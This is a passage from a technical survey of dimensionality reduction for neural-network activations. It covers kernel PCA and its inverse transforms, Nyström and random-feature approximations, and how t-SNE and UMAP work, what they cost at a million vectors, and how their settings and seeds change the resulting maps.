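The learned inverse also adds two settings, the penalty and the second kernel. By default, scikit-learn uses the same kernel in both directions, although reduced vectors lie on a very different scale from activations. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between two reduced vectors can't exceed 2. If γ = 1/4,096, all entries of the second matrix therefore lie between 0.9995 and 1, and an ordinary penalty would outweigh the differences between them. N'konzi and Klus searched penalties down to 10⁻¹², but on their two circles, tuning the penalty alone did not stop the learned inverse from putting some points from one circle onto the other.

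N'konzi and Klus propose a much simpler inverse, x̂ = μ + Bz, where column j of B is Σᵢ aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − μ). They prove that no other inverse of the form "constant mean plus matrix times z" has a lower squared error on the sample. With 4,000 sampled images it ran 845 times faster than the learned inverse and used about a fiftieth of the memory. They compared the two on 1,000 unseen USPS digits after fitting on 2,000:

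| Kernel | Inverse | Mean squared error, k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear (ordinary PCA) | μ + Bz | 0.0053 | 0.0006 |
| Gaussian | μ + Bz | 0.0055 | 0.0011 |
| Gaussian | learned | 0.0031 | 0.0007 |
| linear | learned | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The simple inverse is fast because it does not model curvature. Its reconstructions lie in a flat k-dimensional space, and PCA finds the flat space with the smallest error. On the sample used for fitting, the simple inverse therefore cannot have a lower error than PCA with the same k, whatever the kernel.

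The learned inverse can follow a curve, and its error was about 40% below PCA's with 50 coordinates, but it had no advantage with 100. The kernel in this experiment was so wide that the transform must have been close to PCA's, so the gain probably came from the curved inverse. A curved regression fitted to ordinary PCA coordinates might have done as well. The linear kernel probably failed because scikit-learn's regression has no constant term, and a linear function of centred coordinates can't supply the mean.

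### Landmarks and random features

The two main ways to avoid the N × N matrix both replace φ(x) with a list of numbers short enough to write out, then run ordinary PCA on the lists.

The *Nyström method* compares vectors only with m landmarks, which are usually a random subset of the sample. If c(x) holds the m kernel values between x and the landmarks, and M is the m × m kernel matrix of the landmarks themselves, then

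κ(x, y) ≈ c(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ c(y).

The short list for x is M^(−1/2) c(x). The approximation is exact when x or y is a landmark; otherwise, its accuracy depends on how well the landmarks cover the data. Chang describes a closely related method, which finds the eigenvectors of M alone, and warns that its results depend heavily on how the user picks the points. Poor coverage affects rare features most. If one token in 2,000 names a day of the week, 10,000 random landmarks will include about five such tokens, too few to cover all seven days.

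*Random Fourier features*, which Rahimi and Recht proposed in 2007, don't use the sample at all. They work for kernels that depend only on the difference x − y, such as the Gaussian. The user draws an r × d matrix W of random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 2γ, and r random offsets b between −π and π, then computes

√2 sin(Wx + b).

Multiplying the lists for x and y entry by entry and averaging over the r entries gives approximately κ(x, y).

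Both methods bring the standard example down to a manageable size:

| Method | Largest array if stored whole | Largest array if built in batches | Kept for new vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact kernel PCA | 4 TB | – | 16 GB |
| Nyström, m = 10,000 | 40 GB | 0.4 GB | about 0.2 GB |
| Random features, r = 10,000 | 40 GB | 0.4 GB | about 0.2 GB |

The batch figure is for the 10,000 × 10,000 covariance matrix of the short lists, which a program can compute from running sums, as in PCA.

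However, ten thousand random features may not be enough. The error in each kernel value is about 1/√r, or 0.01 here. In the example with γ = 1/d, the true values differ from one another by only about 0.006, which is less than the error. Some of the error averages out over many vectors, and strongly correlated activations are easier to approximate, but the required r still grows with d. The theoretical guarantee that Gedon and colleagues cite requires r to grow in proportion to d/ε², where ε is the largest acceptable error. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that factor alone is about 410,000, and a covariance matrix with that many rows and columns would take 670 GB.

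N'konzi and Klus tested inverses with 2,000 random features on all of MNIST, using k = 100. Their own inverse took 3 to 7 seconds and under 1 GB of memory, while a random-feature version of the learned inverse took around 30 seconds. With the widest kernel (γ ≈ 0.0003), the learned inverse had the lower error, 0.0047 against 0.0062. With the narrowest (γ = 0.02), its error was about 25 times higher, at 0.12, while the error of their own inverse rose only to 0.014. A nonlinear inverse is therefore possible for large samples, but a badly chosen kernel width can greatly increase its error. N'konzi and Klus leave to future work a Nyström version of their inverse and a proof of how fast the random-feature version converges.

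Kampffmeyer and colleagues also avoid the large kernel matrix K. They train an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input as a vector and reconstructs the input from it, so that inner products between the encoded vectors match a chosen kernel. Each training step uses 200 samples and needs only a 200 × 200 block of K. But their encoded vectors had 2,000 numbers for images of 784 pixels, so the method did not reduce the dimensionality of the data.

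### Invertible kernel PCA

Gedon and colleagues built an inverse that doesn't have to be learned, by undoing random Fourier features one step at a time. The transform computes u = Wx + b, then s = sin u, then the PCA coordinates z of s. The inverse runs as follows:

1. Use PCA's own inverse to get an approximate ŝ from z.
2. Undo the sine with û = arcsin(ŝ) + ū.
3. Find the x̂ for which Wx̂ + b comes closest to û, with a ridge penalty.

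The term ū is needed because many angles have the same sine, and arcsin returns only the one between −π/2 and π/2. Gedon and colleagues define ū = u − arcsin(sin u), compute it from the original vector, and carry it past the PCA step unchanged.

They tested how well the method recovers clean signals from noisy ones. On 2,000 points from an S-shaped surface in three dimensions, 50 random features were enough to match the learned inverse. The method also performed similarly to the learned inverse on USPS, but used 30,000 features for 1,000 training images. By their formula, this takes about 31 times as much computation as exact kernel PCA. On heartbeats from a single electrocardiogram, with 49 for training and 21 for testing, one coordinate was enough for a mean squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The learned inverse did about as well, and PCA did slightly worse.

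This inverse causes problems for an interpreter because it needs far more than the k reduced coordinates. It also needs ū, which contains r numbers per vector and carries information about x. When u lies between π/2 and 3π/2, for instance, ū equals 2u − π, so u can be calculated exactly from ū. Averaged over the random offsets, ū − b equals Wx exactly, so with enough random features one could recover x from the bypassed part alone. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the k coordinates kept the important information. The inverse also can't compute an activation vector for a new point z that no input produced, because z has no corresponding ū.

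### Kernel PCA on network activations

The best-documented use of kernel PCA on a trained network is *KPCA-CAM* (Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues, 2024), which produces heat maps of the image regions that drive a classifier's decision. An earlier method, Eigen-CAM, applies PCA to the last convolutional layer and uses the first component as the map. KPCA-CAM uses kernel PCA instead. It needs little computation because the sample is the grid of positions in a single image, so N is at most a couple of hundred for the usual image size. It also needs no inverse, since the map uses only the transform.

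Karmani and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted region in 5,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often it overlapped the true box by at least half. They also blurred the highlighted pixels and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, where a larger fall is better:

| Method | Correct boxes, VGG-16 | Correct boxes, ResNet-50 | Fall in confidence, VGG-16 | Fall in confidence, ResNet-50 |
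|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA (Eigen-CAM) | 28.3% | 55.1% | 54.8 | 44.2 |
| Kernel PCA, sigmoid kernel | 72.5% | 72.4% | 55.1 | 44.2 |
| Kernel PCA, Gaussian kernel | 63.5% | 64.0% | 54.4 | 37.6 |

The sigmoid kernel, tanh(γ x·y + c), produced much better boxes than PCA but was no better at finding the pixels that the classifier relies on. Each box encloses everything above 15% of the map's maximum, so a map that highlights an object more evenly gives a box that covers more of it. The tanh function levels off for large inputs, which would tend to make the maps more even and may explain much of the improvement. The Gaussian kernel did worse than the sigmoid throughout, and Karmani and colleagues suggest that it overfits. They report only one γ for each kernel, 0.001 for the Gaussian and 0.1 for the sigmoid, so the effect of the kernel is hard to separate from that of its setting.

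*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is about detecting inputs unlike the training data, which can also be done without an inverse transform. The distance between φ(x) and its projection onto the top components can serve as a warning signal, and it can be computed from kernel evaluations alone.

Steering a language model with kernel PCA requires an inverse transform to map the edited activation back to the original space. *Curveball Steering* (2026) fits kernel PCA with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 or 3 to activations from two contrasting classes, and uses the difference between the class means in the reduced space as the steering direction. For each generated token, it transforms the current activation, moves it along that direction and maps it back. It then adds back the part of the original activation that lies outside the learned surface. The inverse therefore only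 has to reproduce the change accurately, which is easier than reconstructing the whole vector. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes this as perhaps the closest method to its own, but derives the change to each activation from a kernel-based objective instead of steering in a reduced space.

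## How t-SNE and UMAP build a map, and what it costs

Kernel PCA uses the same kernel for every activation vector, so a kernel width that suits one region of the data may not suit others. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) set a separate width for each vector. They represent each vector as a point on a map, usually two-dimensional (k = 2), and move the points, mainly so that vectors close in activation space are also close on the map. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) lists about 50 examples of researchers using the two methods to describe what a network has learned.

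### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It first turns distances into probabilities. The probability of picking xⱼ as a neighbour of xᵢ is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₗ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₗ‖²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all vectors except xᵢ. The program adjusts each σᵢ until every vector has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets through a hyperparameter called the perplexity. It then combines the two directions into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2N, so that the values for all pairs sum to 1.

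On the map, where yᵢ is the position of the i-th point, the similarity of two points is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Z,

where Z is the sum of (1 + ‖yₗ − yₘ‖²)⁻¹ over all pairs. This curve comes from Student's t-distribution, which gives the method its "t", and it falls much more slowly than a Gaussian. A point in a plane has far less room around it than a vector in 4,096 dimensions, so the map has to spread out vectors that are only moderately far apart. The slow curve allows this. The Gaussian exp(−r²) falls to 0.01 at a distance of 2.1, while 1/(1 + r²) takes until 9.9.

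Finally, t-SNE moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. At each step it moves every yᵢ a little way against the gradient,

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²).

Two points attract each other when pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ, and repel each other when it is smaller. The loss multiplies each pair's term by pᵢⱼ, so it rises sharply when near neighbours end up far apart but hardly depends on the distance between unrelated clusters. Long distances on the map are therefore not very informative.

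### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a graph instead of a table of probabilities. For each vector, the program finds the n nearest neighbours, where n is a hyperparameter (15 by default). It records the distance ρᵢ to the closest one and gives each neighbour the weight

w(j|i) = exp(−max(0, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ),

with σᵢ chosen so that the n weights sum to log₂ n. Other distance measures can take the place of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

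Suppose n = 4 and the neighbours lie at distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The weights must sum to 2, so σᵢ ≈ 0.41 and the weights are 1, 0.615, 0.297 and 0.088. Neighbours at 90.0, 90.2, 90.5 and 91.0 get exactly the same weights, because the formula subtracts the distance to the closest neighbour. Distances around 90 are typical of vectors with 4,096 independent coordinates. At such distances, a Gaussian kernel of fixed width gives all neighbours nearly equal weights or weights near zero. UMAP avoids this, but it can give a vector with no real neighbours the same weights as one in a tight cluster. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP can find structure in noise, especially in small samples.

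The two directions can disagree, so UMAP combines them into

wᵢⱼ = w(j|i) + w(i|j) − w(j|i)·w(i|j).

For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.72, the probability that at least one of two independent events with those probabilities happens. The graph's weights are "fuzzy" because an edge can be partly present.

On the map, the corresponding weight is vᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ). The program derives a and b from a second hyperparameter, the minimum distance, which controls how tightly points can pack. With a = b = 1, the curve is the one t-SNE uses. UMAP then tries to minimise the cross-entropy

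−Σ [wᵢⱼ log vᵢⱼ + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log(1 − vᵢⱼ)].

The first term draws connected points together, and the second drives unconnected ones apart.

In practice, the program starts from a rough layout computed from the graph's eigenvectors and makes several hundred passes over the edges. On each pass, it picks each edge with probability equal to its weight, pulls the two ends together, then pushes one end away from a few random points (five by default). This *negative sampling* is much weaker than the repulsion in the formula. With n = 15, the weights leaving each vector sum to 3.9, so a pass pushes each point away from about 20 to 40 others. For a million vectors, the formula would push each point away from nearly a million others. Draganov and Dohn point out that these shortcuts significantly change what the program optimises, so the formula is a poor guide to what a finished map guarantees.

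A neighbour graph can capture a shape that PCA can't compress. The vectors (cos θ, sin θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ) have 100 principal components of equal variance, but in a dense sample the nearest neighbours of each vector are those with slightly larger or smaller θ. The graph is a closed chain, which a successful two-dimensional layout draws as a loop. The axes of a UMAP map have no specific meaning, so a researcher would still have to colour the points by some property of the inputs to find out what θ represents. McInnes and colleagues therefore recommend PCA or non-negative matrix factorisation when strong interpretability is critical.

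### Avoiding a trillion pairs

For a million vectors, t-SNE's gradient sums over 10¹² pairs at every step, and a typical run takes about a thousand steps. Storing all the pᵢⱼ would take 4 TB, as much as the kernel matrix in kernel PCA.

The Gaussian is practically zero for distant vectors, so fast versions of t-SNE compute attractions only between near neighbours, as UMAP does. The repulsions are harder to leave out, because every point repels every other.

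The *Barnes–Hut* method, which astronomers developed to simulate gravity, divides the map into nested squares. The points in a distant square all exert nearly the same force on a given point, so the program treats them as one point at their centre. This reduces the work per step from N² to about N log N. *FIt-SNE* places a regular grid over the map, computes the repulsion at the grid nodes with a fast Fourier transform, and interpolates between nodes to get the force on each point.

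Both techniques are practical only when the map has few dimensions. The number of squares, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, grows exponentially with k, and the FIt-SNE program that McInnes and colleagues tested couldn't produce more than two coordinates. UMAP needs neither a tree nor a grid, because its loss has no counterpart to Z, the sum over all pairs. When McInnes and colleagues tested UMAP, its running time hardly changed as k grew. A researcher who wants ten non-linear coordinates can therefore get them from UMAP, but t-SNE would need an unreasonable amount of computation.

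#### Finding the neighbours

Both methods still have to find each vector's neighbours among the million. Comparing every pair takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ multiplications when d = 4,096. Filling the matrix K in kernel PCA takes the same number, but here the program can discard each distance after checking it.

UMAP usually finds each vector's nearest neighbours with *nearest-neighbour descent*, which works because a neighbour of a neighbour is often a neighbour too. It starts by giving each vector a random list of neighbours. It then compares vectors that appear on the same list, keeps any closer neighbours it finds, and repeats these two steps until the lists almost stop changing. McInnes and colleagues cite measurements in which the work grows in proportion to N^1.14 for N vectors, so going from 100,000 vectors to a million multiplies it by about 14, whereas comparing every pair would multiply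 it by 100.

A large d slows this stage because each comparison reads and multiplies d numbers. At d = 4,096, a comparison takes 32 times as much arithmetic as at d = 128. Search methods that divide the space into regions also slow down because they save time by ruling out distant regions, and few regions are clearly distant when all the distances are similar. The layout stage isn't affected, because it works only with the graph and the k map coordinates.

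Nolet, Lafargue and colleagues saw this shift in their version of UMAP for graphics processors, which compares all pairs of vectors by default (*Bringing UMAP Closer to the Speed of Light with GPU Acceleration*, 2020). The neighbour search took 26% of the computing time with a few hundred thousand vectors of a few hundred numbers each, and became the slowest stage on larger samples. Their program, part of Nvidia's RAPIDS library, can reuse a finished neighbour graph, so a researcher can try another minimum distance without repeating the search.

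### Run times at a million vectors

Jung and Jo (2026), in *GPUMAP*, built a version of UMAP that shows partial maps while it is still running. They also timed it without the partial maps, on a single RTX A6000 graphics card with 48 GB of memory, and checked what share of the true nearest neighbours it had found:

| Data | N | d | Time | True neighbours found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptors | 1.0 million | 128 | 56 s | 93% |
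| Product reviews | 1.2 million | 768 | 96 s | 84% |
| Gene activity in brain cells | 1.3 million | 50 | 69 s | 95% |
| Photographs | 2.0 million | 512 | 141 s | 92% |
| Word vectors | 3.0 million | 300 | 198 s | 80% |

The RAPIDS version of UMAP took 50 seconds to process five million particle-physics records with only 28 numbers each. In 2018, McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on three million word vectors in about 200 minutes using ordinary processors, while a Barnes–Hut version of t-SNE took several days on the same vectors.

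None of these data sets has a d of 4,096. If the product-review run's total time grew in proportion to d, a million vectors of 4,096 numbers would take about seven minutes. This is probably an overestimate, because the layout time doesn't depend on d. The 16 GB sample would also fit on the card. UMAP is slower than PCA at this scale, but its running time and memory use alone no longer rule it out.

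Accuracy is more of a concern, because the search found the lowest shares of true neighbours in the two text data sets, even though it reached 97% on a set of house-number images with the same d as the reviews. The map of the reviews also agreed least with the maps from ordinary UMAP. Language-model activations may behave more like the text data, so it is sensible to check the neighbour search against an exact search on a few thousand vectors.

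Several other programs reduce computation further by using less information. *FastUMAP* (2026) relies on at most 5,000 landmark vectors, which, like those in the Nyström method for kernel PCA, can easily miss rare features. It mapped 70,000 images in about 4.6 seconds, compared with about 74 seconds for Barnes–Hut t-SNE. Averaged over nine data sets, a point's neighbours on the map predicted its label correctly 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% for t-SNE.

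Minch (2023), in *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization*, simplified the layout by recording only whether two vectors are neighbours, not how far apart they are. With both methods running on graphics processors, the layout of 1.4 million vectors was almost 30 times faster than with AtSNE, a relative of t-SNE. This excludes the neighbour search, so the overall speedup is smaller, especially when d is large. *FUnc-SNE* (2025) reports that running time grows only linearly with N but that d noticeably affects speed, and its test vectors had just 32 numbers each.

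#### The size of the graph

A million activations with 15 neighbours each have 15 million edges, and with 300 neighbours each they have 300 million. Each edge takes eight bytes (four for the neighbour's index and four for the weight), so the edges take 120 MB or 2.4 GB in total, and up to twice that once the program has combined the two directions.

Raising n from 15 to 300 gives the layout 20 times as many edges to check, but the number of pulls only about doubles, because the weights leaving each vector sum to log₂ n, which rises from 3.9 to 8.2. The work grows more in the neighbour search, because nearest-neighbour descent compares pairs within each list. A list of 300 contains about 430 times as many pairs as a list of 15, so programs often compare only a sample of them.

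The same n also covers a smaller share of a larger sample. In a sample of 10,000 vectors, 300 neighbours are 3% of the data. To cover 3% of a million vectors, each vector would need 30,000 neighbours, for a total of 30 billion edges, which take up 240 GB. A researcher who finds a useful setting on a small sample may not be able to run its equivalent on a large one.

### Placing new activations

Standard t-SNE and UMAP don't produce an out-of-sample transform, because they adjust the N positions directly instead of learning a function from x to y. Most methods of this kind have to run again to include new vectors (Aumon, Ni and colleagues, 2025, *Random Forest Autoencoders for Guided Representation Learning*).

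Running the method again can also change the rest of the map. Draganov and Dohn sampled points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, then added 10 or 20 more points on the same sheet. PCA gave the same picture each time, while UMAP's map changed considerably. If a researcher adds activations from new prompts and a cluster moves, the movement may be unrelated to those prompts.

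UMAP programs can add a new vector to the map without moving the old points. They find the vector's neighbours in the original sample, start the new point at a weighted average of those neighbours' map positions, and adjust only the new point. This requires keeping the searchable sample, which takes 16 GB in the standard case. Because the width σ adapts to the distances, even an activation unlike anything in the sample lands among the existing points, and the map alone doesn't show that this has happened.

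#### Parametric UMAP

Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner proposed parametric UMAP in 2021. It builds the same neighbour graph as UMAP but trains a neural network f to produce the positions, yᵢ = f(xᵢ). Each pull or push changes the network's weights instead of moving a point directly. Once trained, the network can place a new activation without searching for neighbours, so the user can discard the sample. With three hidden layers of 100 units and d = 4,096, placing one activation takes about 430,000 multiplications.

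Jung and Jo consider the fixed mapping a drawback for their purpose, because the old positions don't improve as more data arrive. It can be an advantage for someone interpreting activations, because those from two sets of prompts appear on the same map. However, the mapping network may fit the training vectors well but place new ones badly.

#### Random forest autoencoders

Aumon and colleagues tested how well such methods place new vectors, and proposed one of their own for data with labels. It begins with a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained to predict the labels. Two vectors count as similar if they often end up in the same leaf of a tree. The method replaces each vector with a list of its similarities to selected training examples, then trains an autoencoder to compress this list to two numbers and rebuild it. The loss is

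λ × (error in the rebuilt list) + (1 − λ) × (squared distance from a reference position),

where the reference positions come from RF-PHATE, an earlier mapping method that also uses labels. New vectors don't need labels, because they can pass through the trees without them.

The comparison covered 20 data sets, most of them split into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The score is how often the training points nearest to a test point on the map predicted its label correctly:

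| Method | Uses labels in training | Mean accuracy on new vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest autoencoder | yes | 83.1% |
| Parametric UMAP with labels | yes | 79.7% |
| RF-PHATE with its standard extension | yes | 79.4% |
| Parametric t-SNE | no | 71.2% |
| Plain autoencoder | no | 70.0% |
| Parametric UMAP | no | 65.5% |
| PCA | no | 56.3% |

Much of the advantage over ordinary parametric UMAP comes from the labels, since adding them to parametric UMAP raised its score by 14 points. The fairer comparison is with the other methods that use labels, where the gain is three or four points. Aumon and colleagues ran the competing programs at their default settings, so tuning might improve some of them.

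A random forest autoencoder is a reasonable choice when the researcher already knows which distinction to look for, but it isn't suited to discovering unknown features. Its decoder rebuilds the list of similarities, so it doesn't provide an inverse transform to activation space. It would also need changes to handle a million vectors. In the main experiments the list covered a tenth of the training set, and at that proportion each vector would need 100,000 entries and the whole sample 400 GB. Shorter lists are possible, but Aumon and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the similarities still takes a lot of computation. They didn't test the method on network activations.

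### Maps of language-model activations

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, used UMAP to study how Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time, from left to right. For 10,000 problems, they recorded the final layer's activation vector (d = 2,560) as the model produced the fifth digit. They chose the problems so that carries of 0, 1 and 2 into that column were equally common. They ran UMAP with cosine distance, 300 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.3, which produced a graph with only about 3 million edges.

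The map had ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Within each cluster, the points formed strands according to the carry. Wrong answers lay mostly in the gaps between clusters or strands. For instance, if the three digits in a column add up to 11, the correct answer digit is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the carry. Activations for such columns formed a path through the clusters for 1, 2 and 3, and many of the errors lay along that path.

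Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential* Φ, from the columns to the right. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ, so Φ = 1.51 means a carry of 1. When Φ is close to a whole number, a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of it, making the answer off by one.

They also compared UMAP with PCA and t-SNE using *trustworthiness*, a score that falls when points become neighbours on the map without being neighbours in activation space. With k = 2, PCA scored 0.863, t-SNE 0.991 and UMAP 0.995. PCA showed the digit clusters but not the strands, while t-SNE showed both. The strands are less likely to be an artefact of one program because both t-SNE and UMAP show them.

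PCA's failure doesn't show that the structure is non-linear, though Wen and colleagues take it as a sign that it is. The first two components held only 18% of the variance, and ten equidistant clusters need nine linear dimensions, so a flat two-dimensional picture would lose detail even if nothing were curved. Trustworthiness also measures how well a map preserves neighbours, which t-SNE and UMAP are designed to do and PCA is not.

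UMAP helped suggest the carry potential hypothesis, but the best evidence for it comes from tests that don't use the map. In the original 2,560 dimensions, distance from the middle cluster of a path fell and then rose again as Φ increased. This pattern held for most of the ten possible paths, with exceptions where the answer digit would have to go from 9 to 0. Wen and colleagues also pushed activations along a single straight direction associated with Φ, and the answer changed. A push of only about −0.1 corrected a case with Φ = 1.96, where the model had wrongly carried 2. A correct answer with Φ = 2.36 needed a push of about −0.5 before it changed.

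UMAP can also map the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) did this for two language models trained to detect suicide risk in online posts, one of which was also trained on synthetic posts about under-represented topics. Each point on the map is one dictionary direction, scaled to unit length, which they matched to the topic for which it was most active on average. The map has one point per direction, however many tokens the researcher collected. With 15 neighbours per point, the neighbour graph for a dictionary of 32,768 directions has only about half a million edges.

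Ghanadian and colleagues used these maps only for exploration. To measure how clearly a model separated a topic, they averaged the sparse autoencoder's feature activations over posts on that topic and over unrelated posts, then computed the cosine distance between the two averages. This is safer than comparing gaps on two UMAP maps, because even two runs on the same data can arrange the points differently.

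## How settings and random seeds change a t-SNE or UMAP map

Unlike PCA, t-SNE and UMAP can produce different clusters, gaps and arrangements from the same activation vectors. The differences come from the settings, the points' starting positions and the random numbers drawn during fitting. Removing noise from the activations before fitting adds another source of variation.

### Perplexity and the number of neighbours

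The perplexity, t-SNE's effective number of neighbours, is defined for a vector xᵢ as

Perp(i) = 2^H(i), where H(i) = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

H(i) is the entropy, in bits, of the probabilities that t-SNE assigns to the neighbours of xᵢ. If 30 neighbours have equal probability and the rest have none, the perplexity is 30. Four neighbours with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ give an entropy of 1.75 bits and a perplexity of only 3.4. The user picks one perplexity for all vectors, usually between 5 and 50. In UMAP, the number of neighbours n has a similar effect, because it fixes the sum of each vector's weights at log₂ n.

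Setting a width for each vector removes differences in density. Suppose one cluster is a copy of another, scaled up ten times, and the two are far apart. Its widths σᵢ are also ten times as large, so its probabilities are the same, and t-SNE draws both clusters at about the same size. UMAP's weights behave in the same way. A large cluster on a map usually contains many vectors, which may be no more varied than those in a small one.

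A low perplexity can make t-SNE show clusters that aren't in the data. Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson showed this in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016) with 500 points from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. The map had distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2, but the points were spread fairly evenly at 30. In UMAP, a small number of neighbours, n, can leave the neighbour graph in disconnected pieces, with no attractive force between them.

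A high setting can erase small clusters, including those formed by rare features. Suppose a sample contains five tokens that name days of the week, and their activations lie close together. In UMAP, each of a point's neighbours can have a weight of at most 1. With n = 15 the weights must sum to 3.9, so the other four day tokens can supply nearly all of it. With n = 300 they must sum to 8.2, so more than half of the weight goes to vectors outside the group, which pull the five points towards them.

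### Minimum distance and the distance metric

UMAP's minimum distance changes the layout but not the neighbour graph. The program chooses a and b so that the curve 1/(1 + ar²ᵇ), where r is the distance between two points on the map, stays close to 1 up to the minimum distance and then falls roughly exponentially. Considered alone, a pair of points with a graph weight of 0.5 settles where the curve is also 0.5, which is at r ≈ 0.8 with the default minimum distance of 0.1 and at r ≈ 1.2 with a minimum distance of 0.5. A low minimum distance packs connected points into tight clusters with clear gaps between them, and raising it can fill the gaps. The width of a gap is therefore poor evidence of how different two groups of activations are.

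The distance metric matters earlier, because it decides which vectors are neighbours. For example, the Euclidean distance from (1, 1) is 2.83 to (3, 3) and 1 to (1, 2), so (1, 2) is the nearer neighbour. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 0 to (3, 3) and 0.05 to (1, 2), so (3, 3) becomes the nearer neighbour.

With Euclidean distance, activations can land in separate clusters because their vectors differ in length. For example, the very long vectors at the first position of a text can form their own cluster. Cosine distance ignores length, so it can merge such clusters. Subtracting the mean first changes cosine distances, which depend on angles measured from the origin, but not Euclidean distances.

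### Starting positions and seeds

Once a cluster has formed during the layout, few attractive forces link it to points outside it, and repulsion makes it hard for two clusters to move past each other. The final arrangement of clusters therefore depends a lot on the points' starting positions. If these are random, the halves of one cluster can end up on opposite sides of another, and a circle in the data can appear twisted or broken on the map.

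Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman showed in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021) that most of UMAP's reported advantage over t-SNE in preserving large-scale arrangement disappeared when both methods were given the same kind of start. The earlier comparison that reported this advantage, on gene-activity data, had started UMAP from eigenvectors of the neighbour graph and t-SNE from random positions. Kobak and Linderman recommend an informative start, such as the first two principal components for t-SNE.

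The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. UMAP uses random numbers in both the neighbour search and the layout, so two seeds give somewhat different maps even from the same starting positions. Fixing the seed makes a map repeatable, but it also repeats any accidental split, so running several seeds is a better check of whether a split is real. Differences in rotation or reflection between the maps don't matter, because t-SNE and UMAP use only the distances between points on the map.

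### What a map guarantees about the activations

A map can also hide a real change in the data. Draganov and Dohn ran UMAP on three sets of points in three dimensions: a flat plane, the same plane with a line of points sticking out of it, and the plane with occasional very large noise in the third dimension. UMAP produced much the same map for all three. PCA showed the changes, and so did Isomap, an older non-linear method that measures distances along paths through the neighbour graph and arranges the points to match those distances.

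Researchers often map a network's activations to check that it has learned to separate the classes. Draganov and Dohn tested this use by slowly training VGG11, an image classifier, on handwritten digits. They made t-SNE and UMAP maps of its last convolutional layer at four stages of training. The network classified more than 90% of the digits correctly at three of these stages, but only 72% at the other. About half of the colleagues they asked could pick out the 72% stage from the maps.

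Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so the maps carried some information, but the test was informal and the number of colleagues is not given. Accuracy also depends on the layers after the mapped layer. A network may separate the digits well in its last convolutional layer but classify them badly in later layers, and an accurate map of the convolutional layer wouldn't reveal the problem.

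#### A possible guarantee

Draganov and Dohn also looked for something that a UMAP map does guarantee. They started from locally linear embedding (LLE), with its weighted averages of neighbours, and added one kernel to measure similarity between the original vectors and another to measure it between points on the map. If uᵢⱼ is the weight of xⱼ in the average for xᵢ, the pull between points i and j is proportional to

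uᵢⱼ + uⱼᵢ − Σₗ uₗᵢuₗⱼ − 1/N,

multiplied by a factor that depends on their distance on the map. The first two terms attract points that help to reconstruct each other. The third repels points that both help to reconstruct the same other vectors, and the last repels every pair slightly.

Draganov and Dohn minimised the corresponding loss by ordinary gradient descent, without UMAP's shortcuts, on samples of at most 1,000 points. The maps looked the same as UMAP's, and neighbouring points predicted labels about as well. They conjecture that UMAP usually comes within a constant factor of the best possible value of this loss. If so, two points close together on a UMAP map should come from vectors whose neighbourhoods overlap heavily.

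This would be a useful guarantee, but Draganov and Dohn haven't proved it, and they couldn't reproduce t-SNE in the same way. It would also mainly cover nearby points, not the distances between clusters. In another of their experiments, a version of PCA with two kernels produced UMAP-like maps when it used UMAP's sampled repulsions, but the points spread out over the available space when every pair of points repelled each other. Some of the empty space on a UMAP map may therefore come from the sampling rather than the data.

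### How stable the results are

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) measured how much several kinds of interpretation change when the data change slightly. For dimensionality reduction, they compared nine methods, including PCA, Isomap, t-SNE, UMAP and a deep autoencoder, on small tabular data sets. They either fitted each method to a random 70% of the data or added random noise, and repeated this 50 times.

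They scored the results in two ways. First, they ran a clustering algorithm on the reduced coordinates, gave it the true number of clusters, and compared the resulting groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than they would by chance. This comparison covered only the points that both subsamples contained, which is about 49% of the data for two random 70% subsamples. Second, they compared lists of nearest neighbours on the reduced coordinates, with list lengths from one neighbour to the whole sample.

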